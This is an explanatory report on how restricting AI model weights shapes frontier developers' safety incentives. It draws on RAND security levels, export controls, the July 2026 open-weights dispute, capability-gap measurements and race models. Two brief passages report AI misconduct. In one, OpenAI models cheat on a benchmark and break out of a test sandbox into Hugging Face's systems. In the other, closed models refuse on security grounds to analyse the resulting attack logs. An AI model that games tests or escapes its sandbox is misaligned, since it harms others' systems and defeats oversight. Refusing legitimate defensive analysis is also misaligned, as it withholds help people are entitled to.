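# How restricting the spread of model weights affects frontier developers' incentives for safety

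## What restricting model weights means and how it could affect safety

A large AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it behaves. During training, a computer adjusts them little by little until the model does its training task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Frontier developers are the few companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, and most of them keep the weights of their best models private. Company policy, security measures and law can all help prevent the weights from spreading. People disagree about whether this makes the companies more or less careful about the dangers of their models. Most public debate about weights has focused on other issues, mainly misuse and national competition.

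### What a copy is worth, and why nobody can take it back

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why a thief would want a model's weights first. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and the weights contain the result of that spending and of the data and engineering techniques used in training. Someone who steals them needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which an engineer can memorise, and the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

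Weights are easier to guard than know-how. They form one very large file, terabytes in size for the biggest models, and few people need to read all of it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research ideas are scattered across source code, documents and the memories of staff, and that a short conversation can give some of them away. Restricting weights therefore closes one route by which capability spreads, but ideas can still spread, and so can some of a model's skill through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

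Anyone can download an open-weight model, then inspect, modify and run it on their own machines. A closed model runs on the developer's servers and users send it requests, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, fix faults or switch the model off. This control can also block users who have good reasons for their requests. In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a testing sandbox and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), commercial closed models then refused on security grounds to analyse the attack logs, and Hugging Face analysed them with open models that it could run itself.

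Once a developer publishes weights, it has no access to the copies on other people's machines. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. CFG, a European think tank, adds that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with very little effort. It contrasts this with ordinary open-source software, where review by many people generally improves security. A leak has the same effect as a release. RAND counted one known case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently; the models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral. RAND also concluded that there is no benefit in guarding particular copies of a model that is already public.

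A developer that withholds weights unnecessarily can still publish them later, but it cannot take back weights it should not have published. Open-weight developers are not necessarily less careful before release, because they have only one chance to find faults. The developer of a closed model can patch it after release, which gives it a reason to test less beforehand.

### Kinds of restriction

The simplest restriction is a company's decision not to publish its model weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has so far released no open-weight model, as Masnick (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. OpenAI mostly sells closed models but has also published an open one. Companies can also restrict access partially. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which how open each model should be depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated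 safety.

A decision not to publish means little if someone can steal the file. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-in. It then defined five security levels by the attacker that each could probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- SL2 stops most professional attackers who are looking for an easy target and will spend only moderate effort on it.
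- SL3 stops criminal syndicates and the company's own disgruntled employees.
- SL4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups, the sort that a top state can run more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND's benchmark requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve, but Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a standard for it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Companies do not publish their level. In an undated talk, *Security*, one speaker guessed that most frontier developers had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. If that guess is near the truth, a determined state could probably have taken the weights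 of most leading models at the time.

Securing weights also slows developers down. RAND warned that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels do. Some of its experts thought weights could be secure only if a company cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The staff who lose access may include those who study the model's faults. A company in a hurry has reason to delay these security measures, just as it has reason to delay testing.

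Governments can also restrict the spread of model weights through export controls. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Foreign customers could therefore keep using a Chinese model without having its weights. The draft also excludes technology that is already public, an almost unavoidable exception. The US Commerce Department had gone further in June 2026 when, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreigner could use two Anthropic models.

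Some developers give weights only to approved users. In early 2023, for example, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. By March a copy was circulating online, and this is one of the leaks RAND was referring to. Every approved copy is another one that can leak. Structured access avoids this problem by giving outsiders deeper access than ordinary customers have, on the developer's terms, without giving them a copy of the weights.

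The strictest restriction is to use a model only inside the company. Developers do this with every model for a time, while they test it, and RAND treats internal use as a separate setting in which weights need protection. The OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face were running in such a test, and they acted outside the sandbox even though the weights stayed with OpenAI. Governments may also push developers to keep models internal. Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in 2026 to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, and CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, reports that the options went as far as barring public release.

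### What a safety incentive is

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce danger: research on alignment (making a model pursue what its developers and users intend), testing, delay, safeguards and disclosure. A safety incentive is whatever the developer gains or loses by doing more of it or less. A simple case shows the parts. Suppose a company has a new model ready and is deciding whether to test it for another month. Let Δp be the amount by which that month of work would lower the chance of a serious failure, L the loss that the company itself would suffer from such a failure, and D the cost of the delay, including anything it loses if a rival gets ahead. A company that weighs only these things will wait if

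Δp × L > D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month of testing before release lowers the chance of failure by one percentage point and that a failure would cost the company $20 billion. The testing is then worth $200 million to the company. If the month's delay costs $300 million, the company releases the model now. If a restriction on weights keeps rivals further behind, so that the delay costs only $150 million, the company waits. But the same restriction might also shut out independent researchers who would have improved the tests, so that the month lowers the chance of failure by only half a percentage point. The testing is then worth $100 million, and the company releases the model without waiting. The restriction has lowered both the cost and the benefit of waiting, so predicting the company's decision requires knowing the size of both effects.

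The company's loss, L, can include more than money. Founders and staff may not want to cause a disaster, and a company whose people feel this strongly will wait longer than its financial interests alone would justify. L excludes harm to other people that doesn't lead to legal penalties, lost business or guilt for the company and its people.

Because of that omission, the harm users do with a model is separate from the developer's incentive. If criminals use a downloaded model for fraud, the victims lose whether or not the developer notices. The fraud changes the developer's behaviour only if the developer faces consequences from a court, a customer or a regulator. A restriction might therefore prevent a good deal of misuse without changing how careful the developer is.

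A model's safety is also a poor guide to how careful its developer was. A model may be harmless because it is weak or because a careless developer was lucky, and a careful developer may still release a dangerous one because methods for aligning and testing models are imperfect. Tests that compare how often open and closed models comply with harmful requests are therefore only indirect evidence about the companies' choices. Tech Policy Press published a proposal in August 2026 that would legally require every company that develops a model to reduce the model's risks to an acceptable level, and would treat publishing the weights as a separate business decision. The duty of care would then not depend on how the model was released, though the cost of meeting it might.

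### The dispute of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese open models had usually been cheaper than the leading American models but less capable, and the release alarmed investors and officials, as Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The Trump administration considered acting against such models, including by sanctioning Chinese companies that it accused of distilling American models. OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, said these warnings could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open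 models*.

On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter against restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, so reports from different days give OpenAI different positions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the page that carries the letter, lists both companies. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

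Most of the letter is about economics. Its signatories argued that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, strengthen competition, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. On safety, they conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they opposed prohibition. They wrote that defenders against cyberattack need models as good as the attackers', and that a wide community of researchers can find faults that one company misses. They argued that closed models are not safe by default because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as an ordinary technique and wanted targeted legal remedies for its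 unlawful uses.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His chief worry was that an authoritarian government might build models stronger than America's and use them for military dominance or repression. He argued that open release has little to do with this, since the most dangerous such model might be one trained in secret for an army. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and serious alignment problems. He thought open weights could carry more risk in these areas, because safeguards are hard to apply to them and nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to do harm.

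He asked for tighter control of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, instead of a ban. He agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and partly about competition. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, for example, he feared that an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

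Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can run. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American developers from competition but denied that this was his aim. Masnick was not persuaded and thought Anthropic wanted to forbid everything that makes open models good. Still, commercial interest does not explain who signed the letter. OpenAI and Google signed it even though they depend on closed models as much as Anthropic does, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed.

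Neither side wanted a ban, so the disagreement was narrower than it looked. They mostly disagreed about who might misuse a model and which country would lead. The letter's signatories touched on developers' incentives when they warned about faults that outsiders cannot see. Amodei did too when he asked for mandatory tests, since a company that must pass a test has a reason to prepare for it. Neither the signatories nor Amodei asked whether a frontier developer takes more care when its weights are secure.

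A petition of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the question more directly. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes competitive pressure as a large part of their concern. He counted 1,324 employees of frontier companies among them, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. So senior people at both companies, which had taken different positions on the open-weights letter, wanted a way to slow down that no single company could provide.

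### The channels, and what each side expects

In an early academic treatment, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Nick Bostrom judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly beneficial and the longer-term ones complex. Later writers have described the tradeoff in similar terms. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, for instance, lists outside oversight, faster progress and wider control among the advantages of openness, and misuse among its dangers. People who think developers already move too fast would probably not count faster progress as an advantage.

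A restriction on weights could change a frontier developer's care by at least seven routes.

- Leakiness comes before the rest. Critics of restriction expect capability to spread anyway, through theft, distillation or independent work, in which case the other effects shrink. Its advocates think that even an imperfect barrier buys time.
- With fewer rivals near the frontier, advocates expect less pressure to rush. Critics reply that two or three companies can race as hard as ten, and that customers with nowhere else to go cannot punish a careless one.
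- The reward for getting ahead grows if nobody can copy the winner. To critics this is a reason to expect a faster race. Advocates point out that protected profits can also pay for safety work.
- A secure lead gives a developer months that it could spend on testing. Whether it would spend them that way, or on the next model, is the point in dispute.
- Outside testers can do less without the weights, critics say, so a developer has less reason to fear that someone will expose its neglect. Advocates expect structured access to make up much of the loss.
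- Alignment researchers outside the companies also need models to work on. Critics fear that restriction will leave them with weak or outdated ones and so keep safety methods poor and expensive for everyone. Advocates expect the developers' own researchers, and outsiders on agreed terms, to do most of the work that needs the strongest models.
- Governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than hundreds, and can order a closed model off the market, which advocates count as a large gain. Critics expect the handful to end up writing the rules.

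## How much a restriction slows the spread of capability

Restricting the spread of model weights changes a developer's incentives only to the extent that it changes which other companies have a comparable model and when they get it. If a rival can reach the same level within weeks by another route, the developer's lead is barely longer than if it had published the weights.

### Ways to get a comparable model without the weights

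Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists the routes open to someone whom a developer has shut out. They can build their own model, steal the weights, wait for a leak, distil the model through its public service, buy access through an intermediary, or turn to a comparable model that another company has published. Leaked research ideas help too, since they make building a model cheaper. Each route needs its own countermeasure:

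| Route | What can close or slow it |
|---|---|
| Download from the developer | Keeping the weights private |
| Theft or leak | Weight security, and fewer copies in outside hands |
| Distillation | Identity checks, usage limits and monitoring; keeping the model inside the company |
| Leaked research ideas | Secrecy about methods |
| Independent development | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment |
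| Release by a foreign company | A decision by that company or its government |

Withholding weights stops downloads, and good security makes theft harder. Neither does much about the rest.

A rival can distill a model without a copy of its weights by training its own model on a large number of the original's answers. Any customer can collect answers, so the developer has to tell distillation apart from ordinary use. The rival's model may lack some of the original's abilities, because it learns only from the answers that the service gives. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse than leading American models at writing cyber exploits. The public versions of those American models have safeguards, so a rival collecting their answers would probably see few working exploits. This explanation is plausible, but a weak result on one skill can have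 other causes.

A government can close this route by controlling access to the service itself, but doing so is very disruptive. Khawam recounts that, under the American licence rule of June 2026, Anthropic switched off the two models concerned for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

A rival that has picked up the research ideas still needs chips, so export controls have some effect. AsiaOne credits American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but notes that Chinese companies are finding workarounds. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed a shortage of computing power. He also said that a redesign had made the model 55 times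 as efficient as it was two months earlier. Scarcity evidently pushes developers to use computing power more efficiently, which weakens the controls. Chip controls also act only on training. Commey points out that they may slow the next Chinese model but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing one it has already trained.

Withholding weights holds back a frontier developer's weakest competitors more than its closest rivals. A university or a small firm cannot train a frontier model or steal one through espionage, so it depends on what others publish. A large developer with its own researchers and chips will build a comparable model anyway, though starting from a competitor's weights would save it work.

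### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that performs about as well as the best open one and counting the months between their release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, gives a detailed estimate. The institute's testers gave each model 70 short hacking tasks, pitched at levels from a technically minded beginner to someone with ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

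In a longer test, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model that was seven months older. AISI puts less weight on these attacks because it has fewer such tests, and because a model with the necessary hacking skill may still stall if it loses track of a long plan. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months from the two kinds of test together. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

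However, GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before a large jump in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest advances in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI's estimate cannot be used to predict how long open models will need to match those advances. Kimi K3 gave an early indication, as it was a clear advance among open models but still well short of the April jump. British and American government testers examined it in July for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a benchmark built from 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, the most serious kind of success, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average,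 compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. On that index, the best open models trailed the frontier by an average of three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The index is not very precise. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 152 (uncertainty range 148 to 159), and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158 (155 to 166), so their ranges overlap. Epoch AI's most recent figure, from *Open-weight models* in October 2026, covers only hacking and puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

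By Epoch AI's figures, open models lag more in hacking than in overall capability. The American testing centre CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall capability and one from four months earlier in hacking. The measured gap evidently depends a good deal on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and the gap may be wider than the headline figures.

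For someone who can only download models, the lag is a fair estimate of how long withholding weights delays access to a capability. If Anthropic had published Opus 4.6's weights in February 2026, they would have had roughly GLM-5.2's hacking ability four months sooner. The lag is a poorer estimate of a developer's lead over its rivals, because it reflects chip shortages and distillation as well as withheld weights, and because it is measured from public release, when a closed developer may already have a better model in house. OpenAI traced the July break-in at Hugging Face mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to Commey's summary of its investigation. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too.

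### The leading open models

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to online users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and ranked third in an independent comparison of overall ability, behind one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model. Alibaba was about to publish Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Chinese models had made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called the largest open model in the world.

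American companies also publish weights, but for weaker models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, about 11 points below Kimi K2.6. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models.

Some organisations can't run a model even after its weights are published. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips, which most small organisations can't do unless they rent the hardware or wait for a smaller version. The release therefore most helps organisations that already have a lot of computing power, such as rival developers and cloud companies.

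Z.ai was more hesitant with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it gave the model to selected security partners first and delayed releasing the weights while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). By mid-October Epoch AI ranked it as the top open-weight model for hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This score is hard to reconcile with a lag of six to seven months, unless GLM-5.3 is unusually good at this one task. Epoch AI's broader measure is safer to rely on.

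### Whether the Chinese releases will continue

The Chinese government could stop these releases but so far has not. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models win China users and goodwill abroad and undercut expensive American services. They also suit companies that have too few chips to serve the world's users while training their next model. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness but also for security and better guards against loss of control. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and security. A cyber threat to China's own interests might cause a crackdown, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches online life so closely.

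Chinese officials have meanwhile been preparing ways to restrict the spread of AI technology. Their talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about foreign access also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Export controls proposed in October would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry wants to prevent loss of control over technologies and their improper spread.

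The draft is mild on ordinary open models and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interpreted it as a sign that Beijing wants to show it can stop these exports, without doing so now. Public consultation closed on 15 November. Less than two weeks later, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, celebrated Kimi K3.1 Pro.

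The companies may become more selective about publishing weights before the government requires it. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best open and closed models in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open one can be released under standard procedures. One that matches the best open model needs extra testing and an ethics committee's approval. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek will publish its weights only if an analysis shows a safety margin below critical thresholds.

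Because DeepSeek measures its models against what others have already published, every release by Moonshot or Z.ai makes the next DeepSeek release easier to approve. The same rule would make DeepSeek least likely to publish a model that had caught up with the leading American models. If other Chinese developers adopted similar rules, open models might stay some months behind even after the developers themselves had caught up.

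### Commey's model of who waits longer

Commey expresses the argument about delay mathematically, assuming that each group without the weights gets an adequate substitute at a random time. The rate λ is constant, so a group's chance of success in the coming week is the same however long it has already waited. The average wait is then 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its total rate is the sum of their rates.

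Because the rates for each route add up, closing one route may achieve little. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group's rate of 0.95 a year consists of 0.30 from theft, 0.15 from distillation and 0.50 from independent development and foreign releases. Perfect security would remove only the 0.30 from theft, which would lower the rate to 0.65 and lengthen the average wait from under 13 months to about 18.

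Commey compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, with defenders, the many people and organisations that use models to protect software. His baseline rate is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The average wait is the inverse of the rate, about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders, so defenders wait about four and a half months longer.

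To compare access over the whole future, Commey discounts later years at a rate ρ. Under restriction a group gets this share of the access it would have had from immediate release:

λ / (λ + ρ)

The share rises with λ, so restriction favours adversaries over defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, the share is 0.95/1.30, or 73%, for adversaries and 0.70/1.05, or 67%, for defenders.

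At the same rates, after one year of restriction an adversary has a substitute with probability 1 − e^(−0.95), about 61%, and a defender has one with probability 1 − e^(−0.70), about 50%. Immediate release raises both probabilities to 100%, a gain of 50 percentage points for defenders and 39 for adversaries.

Release may still be the worse policy. The adversaries still gain 39 points, and an attacker may do more damage with a model than a defender can prevent. A defender also gains nothing until a tested patch is running on the machines that need it. Opportunistic attackers, whom Commey treats separately, have almost no way to get a substitute, so restriction keeps nearly all of them out, while release lets them all in. Nobody can recall the weights if the decision turns out to be wrong.

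Commey therefore compares four policies with these effects included. With his baseline inputs, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. Publishing at once with safeguards comes a close second, followed by keeping the model closed, and then publishing with minimal safeguards. But he chose the inputs for illustration, and the ranking depends on them. When he varied 13 inputs within narrow ranges, keeping the model closed was best in 8% of cases; with wide ranges, it was best in 32%. His analysis helps show which quantities matter, but it cannot settle whether to release a model, because nobody has measured the two rates that the argument about delay depends on.

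Commey writes about security, but the arithmetic applies equally to competition. If the adversary is a rival developer, 1/λ is the leader's expected lead. For a company like Moonshot, most of λ presumably comes from its own research and training, which a rule about another developer's weights does not affect.

### What a domestic restriction leaves in place

Suppose the United States forbade its companies to publish the weights of powerful models. Anthropic would carry on as before, since it publishes none. OpenAI and Google could no longer release open models that powerful, but they already keep their best models closed. Small American developers that build on open weights would have fewer domestic models to choose from, and the strongest open models would still come from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A second rule could forbid Americans to use those models, but it would not stop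 anyone abroad from using them or slow the companies that make them. The ban would therefore reduce the number of competitors that depend on published American weights without weakening the leading foreign ones.

A Chinese ban on publication would do more to slow the spread of capability, because it would cut off most of the supply of new near-frontier weights. But Moonshot would still have its own models and, under the October draft, could keep selling access to them abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI would face the same Chinese developers, with about the same lead over them. Measures against theft and distillation affect that lead more directly, because they limit what a rival can take from the leader. How much they would add to the lead depends on how much of the rivals' progress comes from copying, and the published gap figures do not separate copying from the rivals' own work.

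## How the number of rivals affects speed and safety effort

If a restriction on weights holds some competitors back, the remaining developers face fewer rivals. Advocates of restriction expect those developers to slow down and test more. Researchers have examined this expectation using game theory models, in which each developer does what is best for itself given what the others do. Most of the models support it, but a few do not. All of them rest on assumed payoffs rather than records of how AI companies have behaved, so how well their results apply to frontier developers depends largely on which assumptions fit those developers.

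### More teams, fewer precautions

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled N teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

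A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change while the others keep to theirs. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/N. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. But a disaster is now more likely by ε if it wins, which costs it about ε/N on average. Gain and cost balance when

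s = μ / (eN)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The gain from cutting corners is the same however many teams there are. The cost shrinks as teams join, because each team is less likely to be the winner whose precautions matter.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. Take bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 3, so that differences in capability can be up to three times as large as the handicap of complete safety. The formulas then give these risks of disaster:

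| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 54% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its advantage in capability over the second team. It therefore takes few precautions when its lead is narrow. With more teams, the top two are usually closer together, so the leader usually takes fewer precautions.

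The one exception is that extra teams lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, for example, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies the finding that more information means more danger. In the 2013 model, the slightest advantage guarantees a win. The 2024 paper adds luck and varies how decisive a small lead is. Rivals who learn that they are far apart then compete less, while those who learn that they are close reduce safety effort to get ahead. In very decisive races the second effect is larger, so openness about capability is dangerous, but in less decisive races openness can make the race safer.

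Restricting weights probably does little to change what developers know about their rivals' capabilities. Competitors can test a closed model by using the service, just as they can test an open one by downloading it. They lose sight of a rival's progress only when the rival keeps a model inside the company.

Reducing enmity can lower risk nearly as much as reducing the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit. The pledge makes losing less painful because the winner keeps less. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes they all value as highly as their own profits, effective enmity falls by half. In the example above, with five teams that know each other's capabilities, this lowers the risk from 54% to about 33%. Removing three of the five teams instead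 would lower it to 30%.

### Racing for a prize not worth having

The 2013 model treats speed and safety as a single choice. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead let firms divide scarce resources between the two. The firms compete to reach AGI, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

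When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, with invented figures, that winning is worth 10 to a firm, that every firm loses 90 in a catastrophe, and that the winner has a 20% chance of causing one. The expected value of winning is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its rivals will build it anyway, the firm expects to lose 18 by dropping out. Staying in with a one-in-three chance of winning reduces the expected loss to about 15.

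This may help explain why executives who warn about AI also build it as fast as they can, and why some ask for rules that would bind everyone. The two-player model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) produces the same behaviour, so reducing a race to two companies might not end it.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, they also spend enough of the extra on safety to make a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives, but if there are more, a catastrophe becomes more likely. Advocates of restriction argue that protected profits can pay for safety work, which is true in this model only if few firms remain. Dziuda therefore favoured limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, rather than simply taxing or rationing the resources they use.

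### Gan's calculation for two, three and four developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of an extra developer. Its model covers a period of rapid progress that begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own AI model and its own computing power, which it divides among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%, so a developer chooses only how to split the rest, and the share it gives to capability research sets its speed.

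The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. This risk grows with capability and falls as safety researchers learn more, which takes time. Going slower therefore means reaching each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but also spending more months with dangerous systems. In the main scenario the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the overall risk.

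Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. The hazard summed over the whole period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. If H is 1.39, the probability is 75%. V is the amount by which one more month of delay would lower H if every developer slowed down. If V is 1% a month, that month lowers H by 0.01.

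One developer deciding alone whether to take another month compares the danger it would remove with what the month would cost it:

1. Each of the N developers carries 1/N of the hazard. If only one of them slows down, the total falls by V/N.
2. Waiting has a cost even without rivals, because later profits are worth less. The monthly discount rate r measures this.
3. Waiting also costs the developer ground in a contest for a commercial prize. The contest sensitivity κ measures how much arriving early matters: each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Let Π be the value of the prize and B the value that each developer keeps whether it wins or not. The prize's share of everything at stake is then π = Π/(Π + NB). For developers that are level with each other, a month's delay costs κ(N−1)π/N.
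4. The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

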